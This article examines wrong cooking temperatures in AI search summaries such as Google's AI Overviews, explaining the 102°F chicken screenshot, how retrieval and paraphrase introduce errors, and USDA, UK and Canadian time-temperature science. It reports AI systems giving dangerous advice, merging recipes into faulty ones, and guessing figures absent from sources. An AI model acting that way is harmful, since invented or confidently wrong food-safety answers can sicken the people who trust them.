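# Checking AI-generated answers to factual questions: the case of wrong cooking temperatures

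## The chicken answer of May 2024 and what a search summary is

A search summary is a short answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows with or above its ordinary results. Google's version, AI Overviews, became a default part of its results page in the United States in May 2024. Some of its answers to practical questions are wrong. Safe cooking temperatures for meat are useful for studying such errors because food-safety authorities publish the correct figures, which leaves little room to argue over whether a summary is wrong. Mistakes can also do harm. A warning sheet by the International Association for Food Protection describes how a turkey that only looked done made 71 people ill and killed one woman.

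9to5Google (2024), a technology news site, listed mistaken Overviews that were circulating on social media in the week after the launch. In one, the answer to this question was that chicken needs cooking only to 102°F. A person with a fever can be that warm. The official US figure for poultry is an internal temperature of 165°F (74°C), measured at the coldest part of the meat. University of Georgia's *Grilling safely* (2026) gives home cooks the same number. Harmful bacteria die almost at once at 165°F.

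### What is known about the screenshot

Little else about the chicken answer is certain. 9to5Google did not identify the person who posted it, the wording of the search, or any web page that the Overview cited. Information Age's *Google goes viral after AI says to put glue on pizza* gave the figure as 38.8°C, in a list of answers that the outlet could not independently verify. Both outlets may have seen the same post, so their reports may not be independent. The coverage includes neither the original post nor a successful repetition of the search.

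Shortly afterwards 9to5Google noticed that Overviews no longer appeared on a search for the temperature chicken must reach, though they still came up on some similar searches. Google told the site that it was "taking swift action where appropriate under our content policies". The disappearance is weak evidence for or against a real Overview having given a wrong temperature. Google might have withdrawn the summaries because one had, or as a precaution once the topic had drawn attention. It was also soon cutting back on harmless subjects. For The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024), reporters retried six questions that Google had offered as demonstrations. By the end of the month only one still reliably brought up an Overview, and a question about coffee stains on a carpet now led to a passage from a carpet cleaner's website.

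One of the two claims in Google's first public response was that the mistakes came from "generally very uncommon queries". That fits some of the famous cases, since hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat. It fits the chicken case poorly, because how hot chicken must get is a common question, although nobody has published the wording behind the screenshot and it may have been unusual. Danny Goodwin objected more generally in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews under fire for giving dangerous and wrong answers*, pointing out that an audience at a Google event had heard only three days earlier that 15% of queries are new. Rare searches together make up a large part of what a search engine handles.

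Google also claimed that some of the circulating images were doctored or showed answers it could not reproduce. It was right about the doctoring. The original version of The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) treated as real an Overview that recommended jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression, and the paper had to publish a correction. According to a reader's note on X, preserved by the Birdwatch Archive (2024), the person who first posted that image had altered it. Another image, in which an Overview declared it always safe to leave a dog in a hot car, collected over 51,000 likes in a day, and Know Your Meme's *Google Search AI Overviews / Gemini AI Overview* (2024) listed it among the genuine errors. In a longer post at the end of May, Google (2024) said that no such answer had ever appeared, and neither had the dangerous answers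 on depression and on smoking while pregnant. Google's list of fakes does not include the chicken answer, but the list only gives examples, so the omission proves little. Google conceded in the same post that "some odd, inaccurate or unhelpful AI Overviews certainly did show up".

Failing to reproduce an answer is much weaker evidence against it than showing that it was forged. For Tom's Hardware's *17 cringe-worthy Google AI answers demonstrate the problem*, Avram Piltch ran his own searches between 15 and 25 May 2024 and photographed the results. He got the notorious advice to mix glue into pizza sauce. When he asked how many rocks to eat, no Overview appeared until he changed "eat" to "consume", which produced the answer other people had reported. He also had to reword a question about Muslim presidents. Google was blocking embarrassing queries by hand at the time, and the wording of an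 Overview can change from one search to the next, so a genuine answer could easily have disappeared by the time anyone looked for it. Piltch's 17 examples do not include the chicken temperature.

The screenshot plausibly seems to show a real answer, since the answers about glue and rocks were real and no less absurd, but the evidence doesn't confirm that it is authentic.

The example is still useful because a cook needs to know only whether chicken is safe at 102°F, which doesn't depend on whether the image is genuine. A published chart answers the safety question in about a minute, whereas confirming that Google's system once displayed that figure would require the company's own records. Google advised people who came across suspicious screenshots to run the search themselves. As Piltch's experience with the rocks shows, that is a poor way to test whether a screenshot is genuine. It also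 can't establish whether the temperature is safe, because a repeated search might return the same mistake or no summary.

### How a summary comes about

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Given "cook chicken to an internal temperature of", the model assigns a probability to every piece that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different wordings. Training sets the probabilities. If the model produces 165°F, it does so because that number often followed similar words in the training text, not because it looked the number up in a table. The training text comes largely from the open web and includes falsehoods and jokes.

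Such a model can answer from its training alone. A search summary adds a step called retrieval. When a user types a question, the search engine finds web pages that seem relevant and passes extracts from them to the model along with the question. The model then continues this text with an answer, which the search engine displays with links. Google describes its model as "integrated with our core web ranking systems" and says it aims to show only information that top web results back up.

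Retrieval gives the model better material to work from. However, The New York Times noted in its report on the May errors that an Overview can cite a source, but the system cannot detect when that source is wrong. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* adds that the system composes an original answer instead of repeating its sources, so a mistake can enter at the writing stage even when those sources are accurate.

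Older kinds of search result make it easier for someone asking the chicken question to see where an answer came from. A list of links leaves the reader to open a page and notice whose it is. A government table and an anonymous forum post may appear side by side in the list, but they look different once opened. Google's featured snippets quote a passage word for word from a single page and show it above the links. Snippets can be just as bad as summaries. The Journal (2024) reproduced a post by the technology reporter Tom Warren, who had noticed that the advice to eat rocks "also appeared on regular featured snippets". Still, the words in a snippet have one author, and a reader can find them on the original page.

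The words in a summary are new. A sentence in it may not appear on any web page, and may draw on several. A 2023 article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes an error that arose from such a paraphrase. The test version of Google's feature had picked up a web page of ChatGPT-generated text about African countries beginning with K. It paraphrased the page instead of quoting it, and users read that there were no such countries, the closest being Kenya, "which starts with a 'K' sound". A snippet would have repeated the false claim too, but as a quotation from someone else's page.

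Piltch thought this was the main problem with the feature. A bad claim on a website in the search results is the view of whoever wrote it, and Google has only listed it, perhaps carelessly. But readers attribute a claim in an Overview to Google and trust it as they trust the company. The Miami Herald describes this as Google changing from a curator to a publisher. A regional court in Munich reasoned similarly in 2026. It treated the Overviews as Google's own statements and did not accept that false ones were excused because readers could check the links.

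The remaining case is a chatbot that answers from memory, using a language model without retrieval. There may be no source page to open, and the chatbot can't draw on anything published after its training. Google made this contrast in May 2024, when it said that Overviews are "not simply generating an output based on training data". The distinction is less clear now because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and Google has added AI Mode, in which a user can ask long questions and follow them up. For checking, it matters whether the system retrieved pages and which ones it found, but the product's name is a poor guide to both.

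### How widely people use summaries, and which model writes Google's

AI Overviews had more than 2 billion monthly users in July 2025. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) still used that figure a year later, but the number in December 2026 may be quite different. By May 2025 the feature was available in over 200 countries and territories and more than 40 languages. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day.

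Only some of those searches produce a summary, and the share depends on the subject. In a September 2025 lawsuit, Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone*, put the share at 20% of the searches that lead to its own sites and expected it to rise. That is one publisher's allegation about one kind of content, so it can't be used to estimate the share for recipes. The search-marketing firms Botify and Demandsphere measured results pages in late 2024 and found that an Overview and a featured snippet, when both were present, filled about two thirds of a desktop screen and three quarters of a phone screen. Users can see a summary without asking for one. In November 2026 the Los Angeles school district disabled the feature on the devices it issues to pupils.

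The Overviews run on Gemini, Google's family of language models. In May 2025 Google moved them to a custom version of Gemini 2.5. A spokesperson told The Deep View in 2026 that the Overviews are "built on our Gemini models", but did not name a version. Google has since released Gemini 4. An answer from autumn 2026 therefore comes from a very different system from the one people mocked in May 2024, and screenshots from that spring don't show how often the current system fails.

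### The plain question and the less plain ones

A current model is unlikely to answer 102°F when simply asked how hot chicken must get. OpenAI has published a comparison of how its models from 2018 to 2025 respond to the same prompts, including a question about whether uncooked meat is really unsafe and how likely it is to cause food poisoning. GPT-1, from 2018, replied with a fragment of fiction about someone who wanted a cup of coffee. GPT-2, from 2019, stayed on the subject but made little sense. A 2021 model gave two correct sentences but no temperature. GPT-4, from 2023, listed temperatures of 165°F for whole or ground poultry, 160°F for other ground meats, and 145°F with a three-minute rest for steaks, chops and roasts.

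The prompt contained no request for temperatures. The model was from the year before the chicken screenshot, so a good language model could already give the correct figure when the screenshot appeared.

OpenAI chose these examples, though, and shows one answer per model, and the question is only related to the one about chicken. The answer from GPT-5 (2025), the newest model in the series, names poultry and ground beef as especially risky but gives no cooking temperature. The comparison makes it very likely that today's models have learned the safe cooking temperature for chicken. It cannot show how reliably a search summary will give that temperature, because a summary also depends on the pages retrieved.

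GPT-4's answer also contains a contradiction that is easy to miss. The first claim is that beef and lamb can be safely served rare, because harmful bacteria usually sit on the surface and searing kills them. Further down is the official temperature for steaks, 145°F, which is well above the temperature in the middle of a rare steak. Both claims are written in the same confident tone, so a reader can't tell from the answer whether a rare steak is safe.

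A cautious answer is enough for many food questions. In *I asked Gemini if my chicken salad was still good*, Ulanoff reports that Google's chatbot endorsed a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as the "much better and safer option". This is a single anecdote, and the safe reply was easy to give. Other questions require detail, and a mostly accurate answer to them can still be dangerous. In May 2024 the Associated Press asked Google which wild mushrooms to eat and showed the resulting summary to Mary Catherine Aime, a professor of mycology at Purdue University. She found the information it gave mostly correct, but it left out details, and the omission could sicken or even kill someone. For puffballs, it emphasized solid white flesh, which some deadly lookalikes also have.

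A cook may want to know whether a chicken breast that has stayed at 150°F for several minutes is safe. Someone who has memorised only the figure of 165°F cannot tell whether the answer they get is right.

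## What makes a cooking temperature correct

A chicken breast at 150°F is safe only if it has been at that temperature long enough. Government charts for home cooks mostly set temperatures so high that the time hardly matters.

The current US chart, *Cook to a Safe Minimum Internal Temperature*, dates from a November 2024 review. It sets 165°F for all poultry, whether whole, in pieces or ground. Other ground meat needs 160°F (71°C). Steaks, chops and roasts need 145°F (63°C) followed by three minutes' rest. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also issues a shorter version, *Is it done yet?*, which gives the rest time in brackets.

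Ground beef needs more heat than a steak because mincing moves bacteria from the outside of the meat all the way through it, as the official British guidance, *Cooking your food* (2017), explains. Poultry can have bacteria throughout even when it hasn't been minced, so a whole breast needs as much heat as a chicken burger.

All these figures are internal temperatures. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service reports in its cooking guideline for meat and poultry plants (FSIS, 2021) that some plants had mistakenly set their ovens to the temperature the inside of the meat should reach. Setting an oven to 165°F doesn't ensure that the chicken in it reaches 165°F.

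### Temperature and time together

At a steady temperature, heat kills roughly the same fraction of the surviving bacteria each minute. Food scientists therefore measure this in tenfold reductions, called log reductions. A 2-log reduction leaves one in a hundred bacteria alive, and a 7-log reduction leaves one in ten million. The US standard for ready-to-eat poultry is a 7-log reduction of *Salmonella*. Regulators measure *Salmonella* because cooking that destroys it also destroys most other dangerous bacteria in meat.

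Regulators chose seven by assuming that raw poultry could be heavily contaminated. They require cooking to kill enough *Salmonella* that the cooked product will almost certainly contain no living cells. A plant may aim for less if it can show that its raw meat is cleaner, but a home cook has no way to show this.

The hold times for a seven-log reduction come from a 2000 study by USDA's research service. FSIS published them in *Time-Temperature Tables for Cooking Ready-to-Eat Poultry Products*, and the 2021 guideline gives the same range at 160°F, from 13.7 to 26.9 seconds depending on the fat content and whether the bird is a chicken or a turkey. The last column below comes from a simple formula, worked through after the table.

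| Internal temperature | Chicken, 1% fat | Chicken, 12% fat | Formula, 1% fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145°F (63°C) | 8.4 min | 13 min | starting point |
| 150°F (66°C) | 2.7 min | 4.2 min | 2.5 min |
| 155°F (68°C) | 44.2 s | 54.4 s | 46 s |
| 160°F (71°C) | 13.7 s | 16.9 s | starting point |
| 165°F (74°C) | under 10 s | under 10 s | 4 s |

The formula has two parts. The first uses the D-value, which is the time that one tenfold cut takes at a given temperature. If the meat stays at that temperature for a time t, then

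log reduction = t / D

Lean chicken at 145°F needs 8.4 minutes for seven tenfold reductions in bacteria, so D, the time for one tenfold reduction, is 8.4 / 7 = 1.2 minutes. At 160°F, D is 13.7 seconds / 7, or about 2 seconds.

The second part describes how D changes with temperature. The z-value is the number of degrees that makes D ten times longer or shorter. From a known D at some reference temperature, the D at any other temperature T is

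D(T) = D_ref × 10^((T_ref − T)/z)

Raising the temperature from 145°F to 160°F cuts the hold time from 504 seconds to 13.7 seconds, a factor of 36.8. The base-10 logarithm of 36.8 is 1.566, so z, the temperature increase that cuts the hold time tenfold, is 15 / 1.566, or about 9.6°F.

We can test the formula against rows of the table that were not used in the calculation. At 150°F the formula gives a D of 1.2 × 10^(−5/9.6), or about 0.36 minutes, and seven times that is 2.5 minutes, compared with the official 2.7. At 155°F it gives 46 seconds, compared with the official 44.2. The formula is accurate enough to show how steeply the required time falls as the temperature rises. But a cook should use the table, because at 150°F the formula's time is about ten seconds too short to be safe, a larger gap than the table's rounding can explain.

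The mismatch arises partly because bacteria don't die quite as regularly as t / D implies. In an FSIS example, chicken with 7% fat needs 29 minutes at 140°F for a seven-log reduction. By simple proportion, 12 minutes should achieve 2.9 logs, but the researchers' model, which allows for uneven killing, predicts about 2.7.

A lean chicken breast held at 150°F for three minutes has been heated long enough, but a fattier piece needs more than four minutes because fat helps some bacteria survive heat. For poultry of unknown fat content, FSIS accepts the times for 12% fat. Turkey has its own table, and lean turkey usually needs longer than lean chicken. At 1% fat, turkey needs 10.5 minutes at 145°F.

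The times count only from when the coldest part reaches the temperature. The surface also has to stay moist, because drying can make bacteria more tolerant of heat. The surface of chicken stays moist in a sealed bag in a water bath or when fully immersed in cooking liquid, but it may not in a slow, dry oven.

Official tables can contain errors, but misprints are easy to spot because the times fall smoothly from row to row. In the Texas Administrative Code's *Time-Temperature Combinations for Poultry Products to Achieve Lethality*, the hold time at 145°F is 10.5 minutes for poultry with 1% fat, 1.6 minutes with 2%, and 10.6 minutes with 3%. The 1.6 is evidently a misprint for 10.6. Holding the poultry for only 1.6 minutes would achieve about a one-log reduction instead of seven. RiverStone Health's *Time and Temperature Tables for Cooking Poultry*, from a health department in Billings, Montana,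 also has copying errors, though most of them make the times too long.

### Why the formula does not work at 102°F

The formula also gives a result for 102°F, the temperature in the chicken screenshot. That is 43 degrees below 145°F, so D becomes 1.2 minutes × 10^(43/9.6), or about 25 days. Seven tenfold cuts would take about six months, so the formula, read literally, implies that chicken held at 102°F for that long becomes safe.

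The formula fails at 102°F because bacteria multiply at that temperature, while t / D is positive at any temperature, so the formula can only predict a fall in their number. The poultry tables stop at 136°F and don't support using the formula below that. *Staphylococcus aureus*, which can be present on raw meat and poultry, grows between 45°F and 118°F, according to FSIS. In large enough numbers it produces a toxin that causes vomiting, and the cooking times and temperatures in the guideline don't destroy that toxin. Chicken that has spent many hours at 102°F could therefore make people ill even if somebody then cooked it to 165°F.

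For this reason FSIS recommends that plants bring meat through the range from 50°F to 130°F within six hours. British advice for leftovers is to treat 8°C to 63°C (46°F to 145°F) as a danger zone in which bacteria may grow. The upper end of that zone is cautious, since the same page lists 60°C for 45 minutes as thorough cooking. 102°F (39°C) is also in the zone, but no hold time makes it a cooking temperature.

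### How the US figure for poultry became 165°F

Until 2006, USDA told home cooks to cook a whole bird to 180°F and a breast to 170°F. Only ground poultry had a 165°F figure. *Roasted birds get 15-degree reprieve* (Benwick, 2006) reports that the 180°F advice had stood for decades. Commercial processors, meanwhile, could cook to 160°F.

NACMCF's *Response to the Questions Posed by the Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2006), the report of an expert committee that advises the government on bacteria in food, gives three reasons for this gap. Poultry cooked to 160°F tends to be pink and rubbery, so part of the extra heat was meant to improve its color and texture. The wing joint is the slowest part of a whole bird to heat and is hard to probe, but it has passed 160°F by the time the thigh reaches 180°F, so cooks could check the thigh instead. The higher figures also left a margin for home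 kitchens, where cooking is less controlled than in a factory.

FSIS went to the committee after a series of illnesses. In 2005, people in Minnesota and Michigan caught *Salmonella* from stuffed chicken breasts that were raw inside a browned coating. Most of the buyers questioned afterwards thought the product was already cooked. The recommended internal temperature on the package was 165°F, but none of the buyers reported checking it. Among other things, FSIS asked the committee for a single combination of time and temperature for each type of poultry.

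The committee recommended one temperature for every type of poultry, with no hold time. It wanted home cooking to achieve at least the 7-log reduction that processors had to meet. At 165°F, the hold times in the tables are under ten seconds for chicken and turkey at every fat level, which counts as instant, so the cook doesn't need to know the fat content or watch a clock. That temperature is also above the 158°F recommended for destroying H5N1 bird flu, which was a worry at the time.

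An appendix to the report uses t / D to check a second bacterium, *Campylobacter*, whose D-value in chicken at 160°F is about 0.005 minutes, or 0.3 seconds. Fifteen seconds at that temperature, roughly the time needed for seven tenfold reductions of *Salmonella*, therefore gives 50 tenfold reductions of *Campylobacter*. The committee extrapolated that D-value, so the 50 is rough, but no plausible error would bring it near seven.

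NACMCF wanted a safety margin because home cooks are less able than factories to check their ovens and thermometers. Most don't own a meat thermometer or don't use one. Small pieces also cool quickly, and may hold their final temperature for only a few seconds off the heat. A higher target also makes thermometer errors less serious. If a thermometer reads five degrees too high, a cook aiming for 165°F stops at 160°F, where lean chicken needs about 14 seconds, roughly ten more than at 165°F. It will probably stay hot enough for that long while the cook turns off the oven. With the same thermometer, a cook aiming for 150°F stops at 145°F, where the chicken needs 8.4 minutes instead of 2.7.

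Press accounts differ on whether the committee did any experiments. Benwick described months of commissioned study and testing. Science News' *Birds Don't Have to Be So Hot* reported that neither the panel nor USDA's scientists had run tests to confirm the number, and that the conclusion came from a review of past work. The second account fits the committee's report, which relies on published studies, above all the poultry tables. The lack of new tests is a weak objection to 165°F, because the tables are based on laboratory work.

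The committee adopted its report on 24 March 2006, and twelve days later FSIS announced the new figure in *Single Minimum Internal Temperature Established For Cooked Poultry* (2006). The announcement said that 165°F "will eliminate pathogens and viruses", a slightly stronger claim than the committee's, which was at least a seven-log reduction. The old numbers, 170°F for breast meat and 180°F for thighs, remained as advice on taste. An answer of 180°F for a whole turkey is therefore out of date as US safety advice, but a turkey cooked to that temperature will be safe. An answer of 165°F for 15 seconds matches the federal Food Code's rule for restaurants when the committee met, and the committee asked FSIS to work on aligning that rule with the consumer advice.

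### Pork and the three-minute rest

Five years later, in May 2011, USDA (2011) lowered the recommended temperature for pork chops and roasts from 160°F to 145°F and added a three-minute rest. The temperature for beef, veal and lamb was already 145°F, but the three-minute rest was new. Ground meat stayed at 160°F. One reason for the change was to give cooks only three numbers to remember.

After meat leaves the heat, its internal temperature holds steady or keeps rising for a few minutes, so bacteria continue to die while it rests. The USDA judged 145°F with this rest to be just as safe as 160°F without it.

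The FSIS table for cooked beef, which the 2021 guideline applies to meat products generally, requires four minutes at exactly 145°F for a 6.5-log reduction, so a three-minute rest at that temperature would achieve only about five logs. At 146°F the table requires 169 seconds, just under three minutes. A rise of one degree during the rest is therefore enough to reach 6.5 logs, and a thick roast will usually warm by that much. A thin chop that goes straight onto a cold plate might not, although the bacteria killed while it was heating also count towards the total reduction.

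Outdated versions of this advice are hard to recognise. *Temperature Rules!*, an undated USDA handout from between the two changes, lists the modern 165°F for poultry alongside the old 160°F for pork chops, and gives no rest times. It carries the department's name and hotline number, and search engines can still retrieve pages like it. The old pork figure would at worst make the chop dry. Omitting the rest time for a steak or a roast is more serious, because the lower temperature is recommended only with a rest.

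### Other countries' figures

A cook outside the United States may find a different number on an equally official page.

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chicken | 165°F (74°C) | 180°F (82°C) | 70°C (158°F) for 2 minutes |
| Chicken pieces | 165°F (74°C) | 165°F (74°C) | 70°C (158°F) for 2 minutes |
| Pork chops and roasts | 145°F (63°C), 3-minute rest | 160°F (71°C) | 70°C (158°F) for 2 minutes |
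| Ground beef | 160°F (71°C) | 160°F (71°C) | 70°C (158°F) for 2 minutes |
| Beef steaks | 145°F (63°C), 3-minute rest | 145°F (63°C) for medium-rare | seared outside, pink inside allowed |

The Canadian column comes from Health Canada's *Safe cooking temperatures* (2024). It resembles the American advice of twenty years ago, with 180°F for a whole bird and 160°F for pork. Health Canada gives no reason for the higher figure for whole birds, though the old American reason, that a hot thigh guarantees a safe wing joint, could explain it. The Canadian figure for whole birds has also come down, from 185°F (85°C) in an earlier chart, *Food temperature guidelines*.

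*Cooking your food* gives UK home cooks a choice of temperatures and times: 60°C for 45 minutes, 65°C for 10 minutes, 70°C for two minutes, 75°C for 30 seconds or 80°C for 6 seconds. The British advice of 70°C for two minutes is stricter than the American 74°C (165°F), despite the lower temperature. Under the US table, lean chicken needs only 22 seconds at 70°C, so the British time is more than five times as long. At 74°C, the US advice requires no holding time, while the British figures imply about 40 seconds.

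The page doesn't name the bacterium or the log reduction behind its times, so the reason for the difference is unclear. One possibility is that the times are meant to kill a bacterium that resists heat better than *Salmonella*. The 2006 committee noted that *Listeria* does, but excluded it because it normally contaminates poultry after cooking.

The gap between official UK and US advice is widest for pork. Interpolating between the 60°C and 65°C rows of the British series gives roughly 20 minutes at 145°F, while USDA asks for three. The UK page groups pork with poultry, as meat that can have bacteria all the way through and needs cooking until no pink remains. USDA says a chop can be safe while still pink.

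For steak, the positions reverse and the UK is more relaxed. Its guidance sets no internal temperature for a whole cut of beef or lamb, as long as the cook sears the outside. That would explain the contradiction in GPT-4's answer about steak, where the claim that rare beef is safe matches British advice and the 145°F figure matches American advice.

Ireland uses a single round figure, 75°C (167°F) at the thickest part, which the Food Safety Authority of Ireland prints on one of its *Food Business Stickers*. Safefood, which promotes food safety on both sides of the Irish border, gives the same minimum for grilled meat, according to Food Safety News' *Low meat thermometer use prompts barbecue warning*. According to safefood's *Issuing Temperature Guidance to Consumers on the Cooking and Storage of Food*, safefood had earlier brought several agencies together to agree on common advice because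 the temperatures in circulation were inconsistent and might confuse people. Some inconsistency remains, since a cook in Belfast comes under both safefood's advice and the UK page, which specifies 30 seconds at 75°C.

Because of these differences, a summary can contradict a cook's national chart and still be right if it follows another country's. But some numbers are still wrong, such as 145°F for chicken without a hold time, which none of these authorities would accept.

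### Whether 145°F is right for chicken

A search summary that gives 145°F as the safe temperature for chicken, with no holding time, is unsafe. A cook who follows it takes the breast off the heat when the thermometer shows 145°F and serves it. If the centre stays at that temperature for half a minute, the reduction is 0.5 / 1.2, or about 0.4 logs, which leaves more than a third of the *Salmonella* alive. Some will have died as the meat heated to 145°F, but the cook doesn't know how many.

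An answer that gives 145°F for chicken is still wrong if it adds the three-minute rest meant for steaks and pork chops, though the rest makes it look more careful. Holding lean chicken at 145°F for three minutes reduces *Salmonella* by 2.5 logs, so about one bacterium in 300 survives, while the standard allows one in ten million. In a portion that held 1,000 *Salmonella*, about three would survive. FSIS issued its poultry tables partly because some plants had made a similar mistake, cooking poultry by the times for beef and possibly undercooking it.

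Cooking chicken to 145°F is adequate if it stays at that temperature for the full hold time. Lean chicken whose coldest part stays at 145°F for 8.4 minutes in moist conditions meets the same 7-log standard that 165°F is based on. If the fat content is unknown, the hold time should be 13 minutes. People routinely cook chicken this way in a water bath, and a summary describing 145°F as always dangerous would also be wrong.

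A correct answer therefore has to specify the meat, and the cut where that matters, and make clear that the temperature applies to the coldest part. For poultry cooked to a temperature below 165°F, it also has to include how many minutes the meat must stay at that temperature.

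## How a search summary comes to give a wrong temperature

Suppose a cook types "chicken thighs oven temp" into Google. The system interprets the question, retrieves web pages, selects extracts from them, writes an answer and attaches links. Any of these stages can produce a wrong temperature. Google publishes only an outline of the process, so outsiders usually have to infer which stage caused a particular mistake. The query and the faulty answers to it are invented examples.

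### Interpreting the question

The cook may want to know the oven setting, perhaps 425°F, or the internal temperature the meat must reach, which is 165°F. If a summary gives one temperature when the cook needs the other, it can ruin the dinner even if the figure is accurate.

Google searches for the words the cook typed and for several related queries that its model writes. The search engine runs these extra queries at the same time, a technique known as query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a lawn full of weeds, for which the extra queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the chicken thighs, they might be "chicken thigh internal temperature" and "how long to bake chicken thighs at 400°F". Fan-out makes it more likely that the safe internal temperature appears in the results even if the cook didn't think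 to ask for it. But it also gives the model oven settings and internal temperatures together, and the model may confuse them when it writes the summary.

Longer questions leave more room for misreading. Nikola Todorovic, a Google search engineer, said in a podcast transcribed by Search Engine Journal that queries are getting longer because people have noticed that search can now handle complicated ones. A cook might ask whether chicken thighs are safe if they reached 155°F ten minutes ago and have been resting under foil since. If the system treats this as the usual question about chicken, it will answer 165°F, which is correct but doesn't tell the cook whether these thighs are safe.

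Google's general safeguard is testing. Todorovic described how engineers run an experimental version of search alongside the current one on random user queries, and human raters judge the differences according to published guidelines. Even if the ratings improve overall, engineers may go back to fix a bad pattern among the queries where the new version did worse. The AI features go through the same process. It should catch summaries that miss the point of a question, but wrong numbers are harder to catch because a rater comparing two tidy answers would have to know the right temperature or look it up.

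Google can also withhold the summary. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Overviews are meant for queries where they add something to the ordinary results. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cites Google's documentation as saying that they often don't appear.

### Retrieving pages

Retrieval fails most visibly when the web has little serious material on a question. Google calls this a "data void" in *AI Overviews*, its explanation of the errors of May 2024. Hardly any page seriously discussed how many rocks to eat, but a geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website. The AI Overview linked to that page and repeated its advice. The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a joke on a discussion forum.

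Google argued that its Overviews generally don't make things up as chatbots do, and that their errors usually come from misreading a query, misreading language on a web page, or a shortage of good information. That explanation fits the answers about rocks and glue. It is less convincing for the 102°F report, if the screenshot was real, because thousands of pages give the right temperature for chicken. A shortage of good information is more likely for an unusual food or cooking method. Someone who asks how long to hold a pheasant breast at 142°F in a water bath may get an answer based on two forum posts by people who tried it and felt fine afterwards.

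The company announced more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them:

- better detection of nonsensical queries that shouldn't produce an Overview
- less use of satire and humor
- less use of user-generated content where it could give misleading advice
- fewer Overviews for kinds of query where they hadn't proved helpful, with further refinements for health.

These changes affect which questions get a summary and which pages go into it, but they don't include checking the finished answer against an official chart. Forums contain a lot of first-hand cooking experience as well as jokes, so limiting forum posts can also exclude useful information.

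To support its account, Google said that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in its tests, but it gave no accuracy figure for either. It also said that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. Those violations involve harmful or obscene content, so the figure isn't an error rate. An Overview that told people to cook turkey to 180°F would be wrong in the United States without violating any such policy. Google's current help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says more directly than the 2024 post that Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

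Serious pages can also lead to a wrong answer when they disagree. A search about roast turkey might return the current US chart with 165°F, a food blog from 2005 with 180°F, and a page of Canadian advice with 180°F for a whole bird. A filter for jokes and forum posts would not remove any of them. The model might then give only one figure, or give "165 to 180°F", as if the cook could pick any temperature in that range.

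Google describes retrieval as a way to supply the model with "up-to-date web pages", but it is hard to tell whether cooking advice is current. The old USDA handout that gives 160°F for pork chops has no date on it, and a website could copy its figures into a new article. Engineers can favor official sources over blogs, but that wouldn't exclude the handout, which is official. The system would have to detect that the newer chart replaced it.

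### Choosing extracts

A search summary can take the wrong information from an accurate page. According to Todorovic, an Overview draws on the titles and snippets of the results and on further context from the pages. Google tells website owners that they don't need to break their text into small pieces, because its systems can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics.

Each number in a temperature chart depends on its row label and heading. "145°F, then rest for three minutes" is correct for steaks, chops and roasts but not for chicken. An extract that contains the number but not the row label gives the model no way to match the number to the right meat. Ordinary sentences can lose their context in the same way. A recipe might tell the cook to take a chicken out at 155°F and, two sentences later, to wait until it reaches 165°F before carving. If the extract stops after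 the first sentence, 155°F looks like the final temperature.

In May 2024 Google acknowledged that Overviews had misread web pages in a few cases, and said it had improved its algorithms or removed the answers. Giving the model longer extracts should help because they are more likely to include the heading and the footnote, but they also contain more temperatures for other foods.

### Writing the answer from several recipes

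Even accurate extracts can produce a wrong answer if the model combines them badly. This happened with a Christmas cake recipe by Eb Gargano, who runs the food blog Easy Peasy Foodie. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet*, a reprinted Bloomberg story, describes an AI-assembled version with a baking time of three to four hours at 320°F (160°C) for a 6-inch cake. "You'd end up with charcoal!" Gargano said, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers*. Her own page gives the same oven temperature but a baking time of an hour and a half, according to Gizmodo.

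Three to four hours would be reasonable for a much larger fruit cake, so the system may have combined the baking time from one recipe with the cake size from another. Nobody has published the pages used for the answer, and the model could also have generated the time without taking it from a source.

Other bloggers made similar complaints in late 2025. Adam and Joanne Gallagher of Inspired Taste said that Google was combining their ingredients with other publishers' directions, even when people searched for their site by name. They called the results "Frankenstein recipes". In February 2026 they baked a key lime pie from a recipe that AI Mode had presented as theirs. Compared with their own recipe, it used two cans of condensed milk instead of one and left out the cream, sugar and lime zest. PPC Land reports that repeated searches gave them a different recipe almost every time, and that they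 chose one that would at least be edible.

None of these published examples involves undercooked meat. NBC News interviewed Haven Bailey, a food safety specialist at Alabama Extension, for the same December 2025 program in which the Gallaghers appeared. According to PPC Land, she said an AI recipe could give a wrong temperature for chicken, but she was describing a risk, not a case she had seen. The failures shown in the segment included a chicken and potato dish that couldn't be saved and a sweet that one cook described as a "slimy, crunchy sugar thing".

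The bloggers have a stake in the matter, since many report losing between 30% and 80% of their traffic from Google. They naturally publicise the worst recipes they find, so their examples can't show how common the problem is. But the examples are good evidence that it occurs, because the original recipes are public and anyone can compare them with the AI versions. Google told Bloomberg that Overviews are "a helpful starting point" and that people still click through to recipes. This doesn't explain the cake example.

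The same mistake can be dangerous in meat recipes. Suppose one recipe calls for roasting a turkey at 325°F for four hours, and another calls for roasting a smaller turkey at 450°F for two. A summary that combines 325°F with two hours could leave the middle of the larger turkey raw, even though both numbers came from recipes that work. The oven temperature, the time and the size of the bird have to come from the same recipe. A search engine could avoid the mistake by showing a single recipe unaltered, but it would no longer be summarizing.

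### Why the model guesses

Sometimes the extracts don't contain the number. A cook might ask how long a goose breast must stay at 150°F when the retrieved pages cover only chicken and turkey. The model should answer that the pages don't give a time for goose, but it may well write "about three minutes".

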